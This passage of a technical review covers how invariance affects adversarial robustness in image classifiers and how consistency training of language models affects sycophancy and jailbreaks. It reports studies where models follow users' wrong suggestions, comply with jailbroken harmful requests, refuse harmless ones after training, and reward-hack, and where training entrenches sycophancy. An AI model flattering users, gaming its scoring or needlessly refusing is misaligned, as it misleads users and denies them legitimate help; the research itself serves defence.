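Their other networks mix equivariant and ordinary layers. The best design processes the image in three parallel branches, one ordinary, one equivariant to quarter turns and one equivariant to scale. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 was 29.6%, compared with 24.7% with only the rotation branch added, 21.3% with only the scale branch and 2.5% for the ordinary network. But when they put the same kinds of layer one after another, accuracy under PGD was almost zero at larger perturbations. The mixed networks are not equivariant as a whole, so the theorem about gradients doesn't apply to them. Part of the gain must come from something about the parallel design, perhaps the greater variety of features.

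Combining perturbations with the noise, blur and weather effects of CIFAR-10-C also changed the ranking. The table shows mean accuracy over 19 types of corruption.

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.28% | 1.34% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| Parallel, with rotation branch | 13.59% | 3.28% | 0.81% | 0.23% |
| Parallel, with rotation and scale branches | 2.95% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
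| Equivariant layers in sequence | 2.76% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The network with both branches was the most robust of the mixed designs on uncorrupted images, but here it did less than half as well as the ordinary network at ε = 0.01. Adding a second kind of equivariance should not have had this effect if equivariance reliably smoothed the gradients. At ε = 0.04, every network in the table misclassified more than 99% of images.

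### How shift invariance can shrink the margin

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, constructed what may be the simplest example of invariance making a classifier easier to attack. It has two classes with one image each, one showing a white dot on a grey background and the other a black dot in the same place. If grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, the images differ by 2 at a single pixel. The best linear classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, so an attacker needs a perturbation of length 1, which amounts to erasing the dot.

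Now require the classifier to give the same answer wherever the dot is. A linear classifier adds up the pixels with a weight for each, and here the safest choice is to weight them all equally. It then calls an image "white dot" if the sum of its pixels is positive. The sum is 1 for a white dot, so the attacker only has to darken each of the d pixels by slightly more than 1/d. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 0.0013 per pixel, which nobody would notice. The length of the perturbation is

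√( d · (1/d)² ) = 1/√d

or 1/28 instead of 1. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it is 1/224.

This classifier also shows that equal gradients are not enough to withstand attacks. Its gradient is the same for every image and every shift, so it meets the condition in the theorem by Wang and colleagues, yet an invisible change to an image defeats it.

But shift invariance alone doesn't force the margin to shrink this much. Another shift-invariant rule finds the pixel furthest from grey and reports whether it is white or black. To fool it, an attacker has to fade the white dot to ½ and add an equally strong black dot elsewhere, which takes a perturbation of length √(½² + ½²), or about 0.71, at any image size. Invariance reduces the margin from 1 to 0.71, and using a linear rule reduces it the rest of the way to 1/√d.

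Whether the example matters in practice therefore depends on which rule a network learns. Singla and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network that averages over all positions learns the linear rule. Real networks trained on the two images had about the same weakness.

The most informative test on real data used a network with one convolutional layer on MNIST and changed only the padding around the image. A random shift left the prediction unchanged 18% of the time with no padding and 98% of the time with full padding. The more shift-invariant versions were less robust to pixel attacks. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an older convolutional network, was less consistent under shifts and more robust than newer ones. That comparison is weaker evidence because the networks differ in many other ways.

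In one artificial dataset, the effect was reversed, and shift invariance made the network harder to fool. The two classes consisted of waves of different frequencies. A shifted wave is a combination of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so shifts add no new directions to the data. With 50 waves per class, the average perturbation needed to fool the shift-invariant network had length 0.272, compared with 0.129 for a fully connected one. For random patterns, where shifts do add new directions, the average was 0.033 for the shift-invariant network and 0.113 for the fully connected one. Shift invariance can thus double the size of the smallest successful attack or cut it by more than two thirds, depending on the data.

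### Training against both kinds of attack

Robustness to pixel attacks gives little protection against rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial training against pixel changes raised accuracy under the worst rotation and shift from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that the two kinds of robustness can be almost incompatible. In their model, one pixel carries a strong signal about the label and each of the d others carries a very weak one. An attacker who can change every pixel slightly can reverse all the weak signals, so a classifier that resists this attack must rely on the strong pixel. An attacker who can shift the image can move the strong pixel to any of N positions, where it is hard to tell from its noisy neighbours. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 7 × 7 = 49. A classifier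 that resists shifts therefore has to rely on the weak pixels. For every classifier, the average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least

½ − O(1/√N)

where O(1/√N) stands for a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. When N is large, no classifier does much better on average than guessing.

On photographs, the conflict is much milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained one CIFAR-10 network only against pixel changes of up to 4/255, and it had 71.0% accuracy under that attack. Another, trained only against rotations and shifts, had about 83% under those. A network trained against both had 65.7% when the attacker could choose the more damaging attack for each image. Without any conflict, accuracy could have been at most 71.0%, so resisting both attacks lowered it by about five points. Photographs carry information about the label in many pixels and shapes, which may explain why the conflict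 is so much milder than in the theorem.

An attacker can also rotate an image and then change its pixels. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, measured how much harder this combined attack is to resist. The table shows the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks. The last network in the table was trained on a random mixture of pixel attacks, rotations with shifts, and the two combined.

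| Trained against | Unmodified images | Pixel attack | Rotations and shifts | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.7% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 0.0% |
| Rotations and shifts | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 3.5% |
| All three | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 35.3% |

Training for spatial robustness gave no protection against the pixel attack, and the network trained against pixel changes did worse on rotations and shifts than one with ordinary training. The network with mixed training came within four points of the pixel-trained network and six points of the spatially trained one, but it scored 14 points lower under the combined attack than under the pixel attack alone.

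### A theorem about the trade-off and two trends

Kamath and colleagues proved a trade-off for random rotations instead of worst-case ones. Their model also has one strong feature, x₀, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability p, and many weak ones. A rotation moves the weak features around but leaves x₀, the central pixel, in place. They showed that if a classifier's accuracy under pixel attack is at least 1 − η, its accuracy under random rotations is at most

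η · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% accuracy under pixel attack has η = 0.01, so its accuracy under rotations can't exceed 19%.

The limit loosens quickly as accuracy under pixel attack falls. At 95% accuracy, η is 0.05 and the limit is 0.05 × 19, or 95%. A classifier that reads only x₀ reaches 95% under both attacks, because rotations don't move x₀ and a small perturbation can't change its sign. The theorem therefore rules out near-perfect robustness to both attacks but allows 95%, which is far above what any network achieves on attacked photographs. The two kinds of robustness conflict much more in Tramèr and Boneh's model, because shifts can move the strong pixel there.

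Kamath and colleagues found that as they trained networks on a wider range of random rotations, the networks became more invariant to rotation but less stable under pixel attack. This happened with both ordinary convolutional networks and rotation-equivariant ones. As they trained adversarially with larger pixel changes, the networks kept their predictions less often under rotations and shifts. Both trends appeared on several datasets.

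The table shows how large the trends are for one CIFAR-10 network, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and random rotations by any angle.

| Training | Unmodified images | Pixel attack | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.05% | 34.0% |
| Random rotations | 85.0% | 0.00% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, on randomly rotated images | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
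| Adversarial, then random rotations | 85.5% | 0.00% | 84.0% |
| Random rotations, then curriculum | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Without adversarial training, the network had almost no accuracy under pixel attacks of size 8/255, whether or not it was trained on rotated images. The loss of pixel robustness from rotation training was therefore visible only at much smaller perturbations, such as 2/255. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on rotated images by only one point. Training one network to withstand both rotations and pixel attacks lowered accuracy under pixel attack by 12 points compared with adversarial training alone, and accuracy on rotated images by 30 points compared with rotation training alone.

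Doing one kind of training after the other doesn't solve the problem, because the network loses the robustness it learned first. Kamath and colleagues reduced the conflict, but did not remove it, with a curriculum that makes the task harder in stages. Each time the learning rate dropped, they widened the range of rotations, for example from 120 to 150 and then 180 degrees in either direction, and raised the allowed pixel change from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255. When training started with random rotations alone, the curriculum gained four points under pixel attack, nine on rotated images and twelve on unmodified ones, compared with full-strength training on both from the beginning.

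### How both sets of results can hold

Invariance to rotation or shifts can raise or lower a network's pixel robustness. It can raise it by helping the network find the right pattern from limited data. In the quarter-turn example with Gaussian noise, this reduced the robust error from 53% to 0.03%. But invariance also restricts where the boundary between classes can go, because the boundary has to separate whole orbits instead of single images. The margin shrinks if orbits of different classes come close together, or if training produces a poor invariant rule, as with the two dots. Which effect is larger depends on the data, the transformations and the learning method, so a gain from quarter turns in one experiment doesn't contradict a loss from shifts in another.

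The comparisons also change other things besides invariance. Rotation training makes the task harder and lowered the clean accuracy of the network above by eight points, which may explain some of the network's lost stability. Wang and colleagues' parallel branches add new kinds of features. Singla and colleagues' padding experiment comes closest to changing only invariance, but it used a very small network on handwritten digits.

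There is one benefit against pixel attacks that doesn't depend on the data. Suppose a model is exactly invariant to a transformation g that only rearranges pixels, such as a quarter turn. If an attacker applies g to an image x and then adds a perturbation δ, the prediction is

f(g(x) + δ) = f(g(x + g⁻¹(δ))) = f(x + g⁻¹(δ))

where g⁻¹ undoes g. The perturbation g⁻¹(δ) has the same size as δ, so the attacker could have achieved the same result without rotating the image. Kamath and colleagues make the same observation about attacks on transformed data. A model with this invariance and 50% robust accuracy keeps its 50% under the combined attack, whereas the best network by Rowe and colleagues fell from 49.5% to 35.3%. Invariance thus extends whatever pixel robustness a model has to the whole orbit. If the model has none, there is nothing to extend, and it still needs adversarial training or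 another defence, with the large demand for data that this brings. (Adversarial training can also make a model ignore changes that matter, which is a separate problem.)

### Symmetry at test time and in guarantees

A model can also use symmetry after training. Engstrom and colleagues classified several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each test image and took the most common answer. For a CIFAR-10 network with worst-of-ten training, this voting raised accuracy under the worst rotation and shift from 71.2% to 81.5%, and clean accuracy from 91.0% to 93.4%. But it lowered the worst-case accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 26.0% to 18.8%.

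*Robust Perception through Equivariance* (Mao et al., 2022) uses symmetry to defend against pixel attacks. An attack that changes the prediction often also disrupts the match between how the image moves and how the network's features move. The method searches for a small correction to the input that restores this match, then classifies the corrected image without changing the network. An attacker who knows about such a defence can look for perturbations that change the label but preserve the match, so the defence's value depends on how much harder these are to find than ordinary attacks.

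Invariance can also extend a robustness guarantee to more inputs. Suppose a certificate shows that no perturbation shorter than r changes a model's prediction on x. If the model is exactly invariant under rotations, which don't change lengths, the guarantee also covers every input within r of any rotated version of x. This matters for molecules and three-dimensional scans, where rotating the whole object changes its coordinates by a large amount without changing what it is. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) developed guarantees of this type in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*. They also derived the strongest guarantees possible from the same information, and found that the simple extension described above comes close to them in practical cases.

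Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) proposed a definition of robustness for tasks that require equivariance rather than invariance, such as predicting the forces on a molecule's atoms. The definition accounts for the task's symmetry. They showed that a model meets this definition if it has the same equivariance as the task and is robust to small perturbations in the usual sense.

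## Does training language models for consistent answers make them more robust?

A user may reword a question, format it differently, add an irrelevant remark or mention the answer they expect, and the right answer usually stays the same. Developers can train a language model to ignore such changes, even though no angle or distance describes them. This makes models much more robust to the kind of change used in training and somewhat more robust to others, but it can also make them ignore users who are right.

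### How much wording matters

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, gave four models the same tasks in several phrasings. One phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variability came from the combination of phrasing and question, so a phrasing that helped with one question could hurt with another. Average accuracy can hide these differences because the gains and losses partly cancel.

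The apparent size of the problem depends on how answers are scored. Sadrieh cites Sclar and colleagues, who found a gap of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. But *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, attributes much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring that misses correct answers when they are worded unexpectedly. Performance varied much less across templates when a language model judged the answers.

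Rewording a prompt can still make a large difference on open-ended tasks. In *AlienBench* (2026), the average novelty score of creatures invented by Mistral Large 4 ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings of one prompt. That model was the most sensitive to rewording, and some of the range is probably chance because each wording had only ten responses.

### Training a model on its own answers

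Suppose a plain prompt asks whether Saturn or Jupiter is larger, and the model answers "Jupiter". The trainer records this answer and adds a misleading remark to the prompt, such as "I think it's Saturn". Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded answer more likely after the altered prompt. If x′ is the altered prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the recorded answer, training minimises

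−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that trains a model to match its outputs to its own answer to the plain prompt, so nobody has to supply the right answer.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared it with a method that matches activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. Its loss is the average of

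‖hₜₗ(x′) − h⁰ₜₗ(x)‖²

over all layers l and all tokens t in the ending that the two prompts share. Here x is the plain prompt, h stands for the activations of the model in training, and h⁰ for those of the original model.

To check whether this could work, they first copied activations from the plain prompt into the model while it processed the altered one. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying activations at a single layer gave only 65%.

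The two methods change a model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, output matching made the answers agree but pushed the activations for the two prompts further apart.

### Effects on sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when that view is wrong. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on prompts in which the user suggests an answer. On new tasks, a wrong suggestion made the model choose that answer an extra 23% of the time before training and an extra 3% after.

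For eight kinds of misleading influence absent from training, such as an irrelevant fact or a wrongly solved example, consistency training reduced the average effect from 43% to 27%. Fine-tuning on the model's answers to plain prompts, with no misleading text, alone reduced it to 38%. Consistency training hardly reduced the effect of the order of two options (51% to 49%), perhaps because an order contains no text to ignore.

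Irpan and colleagues tested four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a frontier model at the time. For comparison, they also tested fine-tuning on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and direct preference optimization, which makes the answer to the plain prompt more likely relative to the model's answer to the altered one. The table shows how often two of the models chose a user's wrong suggestion, and their accuracy on unmodified questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

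| Training | Gemma 3 27B, chose wrong suggestion | Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose wrong suggestion | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 81.4% | 14.0% | 90.3% |
| Older model's answers | 27.0% | 79.7% | 18.6% | 66.4% |
| Preference optimization | 27.5% | 82.9% | 27.0% | 89.6% |
| Output matching | 20.5% | 82.3% | 10.8% | 89.1% |
| Activation matching | 19.9% | 83.3% | 13.3% | 87.8% |

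Neither consistency method lowered MMLU accuracy by more than 2.5 points in any of the five models, but the gains in robustness were smaller than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model would sometimes choose the suggested wrong answer even without the suggestion. Assuming mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, we can subtract these cases and estimate that output matching cut the effect of the suggestion from about 26 points to 15 in Gemma and from about 11 to 7 in Gemini.

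### Effects on harmful compliance

A jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with other text so that the model answers what it would otherwise refuse. In this case, the plain prompt is the request alone, and the target is the model's refusal. Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. They measured needless refusals with harmless requests that look harmful. The older answers in this experiment came from the previous generation of Google models.

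| Training | Gemma 3 27B, complied with harmful requests | Gemma 3 27B, answered harmless requests | Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied with harmful requests | Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 97.1% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Older model's answers | 6.1% | 69.9% | 11.2% | 87.5% |
| Preference optimization | 5.6% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| Output matching | 11.0% | 89.4% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
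| Activation matching | 56.3% | 100.0% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

Output matching protected both models far better than activation matching, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. This test has only 105 requests, all chosen to look suspicious, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data would reduce these refusals, but they didn't test this.

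Training on the model's own answers had no clear advantage here over training on an older model's. With the older model's answers, Gemini complied with more harmful requests but refused fewer harmless ones, while Gemma did the opposite.

### Later methods and their costs

In output matching, the recorded answers stay fixed while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model in training answer the altered prompt itself. A frozen copy of the original model, which receives the plain prompt, then scores every token of that answer. Training reduces

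log p(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p₀ is the frozen copy's probability. The model therefore learns from the answers it currently gives, including its mistakes.

Across three models, answers matched a user's wrong suggestion on average 15.4% of the time without training, 11.2% after training on fixed answers and 8.1% with the new method. After training against sycophancy with fixed answers, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, lost 15 to 35 points on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, compared with at most about seven points with the new method. Losses are therefore not always as small as those Irpan and colleagues measured.

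Han and colleagues also trained a separate attacker against each defended model. On harmful requests that the attacker had not trained on, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against models trained with the new method, compared with 97% for undefended models. This test is harder than a fixed list of jailbreaks, but a stronger attacker might do better, as with images.

Consistency training against one problem can also reduce another. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that output matching against jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy. But whether the training helps can depend on what it matches. When users repeatedly reject its answers, Gemma 3 27B starts to produce text that resembles distress. Output matching almost eliminated this behavior, while every method that matched internal states made it worse.

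Simple rewordings were harder to train for. Sadrieh tested a penalty for inconsistent answers across phrasings, but its gains did not transfer beyond the training distribution. Training on many phrasings without a penalty gave the highest accuracy. However, for 57% of the model's parameters, at least two phrasings required opposite changes. Resolving these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation per question in models with all parameters trainable, with little loss of accuracy.

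### When the user is right

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe sycophancy as a failure of invariance. But whether two prompts mean the same thing is a judgement, unlike the angle of a rotation, which can be measured. A chain of rewordings can drift to a different question even if each step seems harmless. One rewording in *AlienBench* includes the detail that the creature "evolved" on its planet, which may call for a different kind of creature.

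A user's opinion can also be evidence. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data with four consistency methods. They then tested correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, which the original evaluations of these methods had not done. On questions that the models got wrong without a suggestion, the models followed both kinds more than half the time before training and far less often afterwards. Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

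Whether that is a good trade depends on who knows more. Suppose a model is right on a share a of questions and a user on a share r, independently of each other. If the model switches to the user's answer with probability f whenever they disagree, it gains f · r(1 − a) in accuracy and loses f · (1 − r)a, for a net change of

f · (r − a)

Ignoring users therefore helps only if they are right less often than the model. A model with 80% accuracy that ignores a specialist with 95% accuracy forgoes a gain of up to 15 percentage points.

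Gupta and colleagues tried to preserve the influence of correct suggestions by choosing training targets based on whether the suggestion was right. This mostly weakened the training, so wrong suggestions regained influence too. They point to a more promising approach by Qian Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with suggestions that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether or not the suggestion was right. Those models still did well when the suggestion was right.

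The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. During training, it always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, matching activations or attention patterns (which record how strongly each token draws on the others) removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. Output matching trained with suggestions in several positions also protected against suggestions at the end, but on Llama this halved the protection against suggestions at the front.

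Matching attention removed only about half of the harmful effect on Gemma, even for the kind of suggestion used in training. Gautam and colleagues had reported an average reduction of about 98% across five models on held-out tests.

These limits may arise partly because training weakens the influence of suggestions without removing the mechanism behind it. Gupta and colleagues took a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and reset them to their values for the plain prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

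Both models are small and answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering might judge suggestions better. But Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Tang and Khanna in which two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models also agreed less with users who were right after similar training.

### Making a model consistently wrong

Consistency training aims to reduce only the inconsistency rate in the first section's inequality, not the clean error. It trains the model to answer altered prompts as it answers the plain prompt, so a fault in the plain prompt's answer can spread to the altered prompts.

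Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this by giving models a fault before the consistency training. They made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then also confirmed wrong answers. Consistency training by activation matching raised the rate of this behaviour by an average of 18.8 percentage points. Output matching raised it by an average of 10.0 points, but this result varied too much between runs to be conclusive.

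The same two methods reduced another fault, reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The rate fell by 55.2 points with activation matching and 48.5 with output matching. Africa and Mani suggest that the effects differed because sycophancy was the more stable fault. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely, so pressure towards consistency would reinforce sycophancy but disrupt reward hacking.

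These results are compatible with the improvements in Gemma and Gemini, which usually gave good answers to plain prompts even before the training. Across the consistency methods Africa and Mani compared on Llama, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in the base models but barely changed in the versions Meta had already trained as assistants. Consistency training is therefore riskier before a model has learned to answer well.

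## Can training against small perturbations make a model too invariant?

A language model that has learned to ignore users' wrong suggestions may also ignore correct ones. Adversarial training can cause a similar problem in image classifiers. It trains a model to be invariant within a ball of radius ε around each training image, giving every image in the ball the same label. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a popular view of adversarial training as the "ultimate" data augmentation, because it adds the most confusing copy of each example. But as with any augmentation, the correct label for each copy must be the same as for the original.

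A model can fail in two opposite ways. Let f(x) be its prediction for an image x, and o(x) the label people would give. Suppose the model classifies x correctly, and let x* be an altered version of x.

- The model is too sensitive if f(x*) ≠ f(x) although o(x*) = o(x).
- The model is too invariant if f(x*) = f(x) although o(x*) ≠ o(x).

If someone redraws part of a 3 so that it becomes a 5 and the model still outputs "3", the model is too invariant. Robust accuracy can't detect this failure because it is computed using the label of the original image, so the "3" counts as correct.

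### Different images with the same output

Ordinary training can already make a network too invariant. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with an invertible network. Most classifiers lose information at every layer, but theirs turns the d numbers of an image into d other numbers from which one can recover the image exactly. Only the first few outputs, one score per class, determine the prediction.

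Call the scores s and the ignored numbers n. Jacobsen and colleagues took s from one image and n from another, and ran the network F backwards:

x* = F⁻¹( s from image A, n from image B )

The new image has exactly the same scores as A, so the network gives it the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the image looks like B. The network's error on ImageNet was 29.5%, slightly lower than the 30.4% of a ResNet18. A gradient-based search also found such images for a standard 152-layer network.

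They blame cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, because it rewards scores that predict the label, whether or not they use all the evidence. If one feature predicts the label well enough, the network can ignore the others. On MNIST, a second classifier given only the ignored numbers was more accurate than the network itself.

To fix this, they train a second classifier of this kind alongside the network, and train the network to make it fail. This forces information about the label into the scores. After this training, swapping the ignored numbers changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

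To test the remedy under distribution shift, they added one pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the class, and left it out of the test images. The invertible network's test error was 57.1% with the usual loss and 34.7% with the remedy. When the training images had background textures that revealed the class and the test images had random textures, the errors were 73.7% and 60.0%. The remedy helps, but the network still misclassifies about a third of the digits when the pixel is missing, so it still ignores a lot of their shape.

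### Digits that people relabel

Jacobsen and colleagues did not limit how much an image could change, and their networks had no adversarial training. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether adversarial training makes the problem worse, using changes within the bound that robust models are supposed to resist. The paper used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models resisted large perturbations.

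For each of 100 test digits, a program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized the training images of other digits and searched them for a close match. It then moved every pixel of the test digit towards the match by at most ε, which was 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Another version changed as few pixels as possible, by any amount, and its successful changes affected about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. A member of the team also altered digits by hand.

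Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program's alterations succeeded on 21% of digits at ε = 0.3, 37% at ε = 0.4 and 55% when it changed a few pixels. The alterations made by hand succeeded on 88% of digits at ε = 0.4.

The table shows how often three networks' labels matched people's new labels for the digits that the program had successfully altered. Binary-ABS is a defence that does not use adversarial training.

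| Network | Few pixels changed | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

By the usual measure, Binary-ABS has 60% robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 and the ordinary network has 0%, yet the ordinary network agreed with people far more often. The samples are small, with only about 21 digits at ε = 0.3, and the ordinary network also did badly on them. But all five robust networks in the study did worse than the ordinary one on every type of alteration. Agreement with people also fell as the ε used in adversarial training rose, and even networks trained at an ε below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

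One network was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% of its test predictions correct under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On all 100 digits that the program altered within this limit, the network's predictions matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's answers only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label is still correct after the change.

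Such a network can do well on the test set because MNIST contains only neat, centred digits, unlike the altered ones. The number of bright pixels doesn't define an 8, but it is a fairly good sign of one in this dataset and remains one under large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training brought networks' labels closer to people's. Invariance to changes that don't matter therefore reduced the excessive invariance, but when these networks had trained against large perturbations, they still did worse than the ordinary one.

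### Why no single radius is right

Tramèr and colleagues also explain why choosing ε more carefully can't remove the problem. They call a distance measure aligned with people's labels if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. Pixel distances are not aligned. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by the same distance as adding noise that nobody would notice.

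If the distance is misaligned for an image x, some image x₁ with the same label is further from x than x₂, the nearest image with a different label. Let ε* be the distance from x to x₂. If the trainer chooses an ε below ε*, x₁ lies outside the ball of radius ε around x, and the model may wrongly change its prediction there. If ε is above ε*, x₂ lies inside the ball, and a model that keeps its prediction constant throughout the ball gets x₂ wrong.

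An aligned distance would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Anyone with such a distance could store one example of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest example.

The proof means that keeping predictions constant within a fixed radius can't guarantee success. A model can still avoid both failures, as a perfect classifier would. How much this matters depends on the size of ε. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255, about three times the usual bound of 8/255, can reliably mislead people. Bartoldson and colleagues found that even at the usual bound, some attacked images no longer show their labelled class.

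### A useful feature that a robust model must ignore

Adversarial training also usually lowers clean accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues built a task where this is unavoidable. As in Kamath and colleagues' model, a strong feature, x₁, equals the label y (+1 or −1) with probability p = 0.95. Each of d weak features is y times a small number η, plus noise with standard deviation 1.

Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves their average from about 0.03y to about −0.03y, so it has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same attack can't change the sign of x₁. A robust classifier must therefore ignore the weak features, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

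In general, if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

This bound has the same form as the one for rotations, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. More data would not help, because the limit applies to every possible classifier.

Whether the attack preserves the label is debatable, however. Suppose x₁ is +1 and the other features average −0.03, as they typically do after an attack on an input labelled +1. Among unmodified inputs with these values, the odds that the label is −1 are more than three million to one. The robust classifier has to output +1 anyway, so by the statistics of the task it is too invariant. But if the weak features stand for patterns in a photograph that people can't see, the classifier should ignore them. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that image classifiers rely on such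 patterns, and lose accuracy when training stops them from using them.

### Setting the balance with TRADES

Zhang and colleagues, who split robust error into clean error and boundary error, give an even simpler example. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The perfect classifier has no clean error but 100% robust error, because an attack of size ε can move any point into a neighboring stripe, where the correct label is different. A classifier that always outputs "positive" has 50% clean error and 50% robust error.

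Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part of the error. It minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′))

where the maximum is over all x′ within ε of x. (They write the weight β as 1/λ.) The first term lowers the clean error, and the second pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The second term contains no label, so it is consistency regularization with the worst perturbation instead of a random one. The table shows the effect of the weight on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, with boundary error calculated from the two accuracies.

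| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, clean accuracy varied by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights, probably because the task is easier.

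### When the loss comes from limited data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that clean accuracy can fall even if every perturbation preserves the label and a perfect, fully robust model exists. The following example uses the paper's setting with specific numbers.

Suppose the correct answer for an input (x₁, x₂, x₃) is x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with answer 1. Many linear models fit it, and we choose the one with the smallest weights, (0, 0, 1). Adding the perturbation (1, 1, −1) to an input leaves the correct answer unchanged, so augmentation gives a second training input, (1, 1, 0), also with answer 1. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are (½, ½, 1).

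The new model is exactly invariant to the perturbation, as it should be. But it has reached this invariance partly by giving weight to x₂, which is irrelevant. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero with variances of 1 and 9, the average squared error on unmodified inputs rises from 1 to

½² · 1 + ½² · 9 = 2.5

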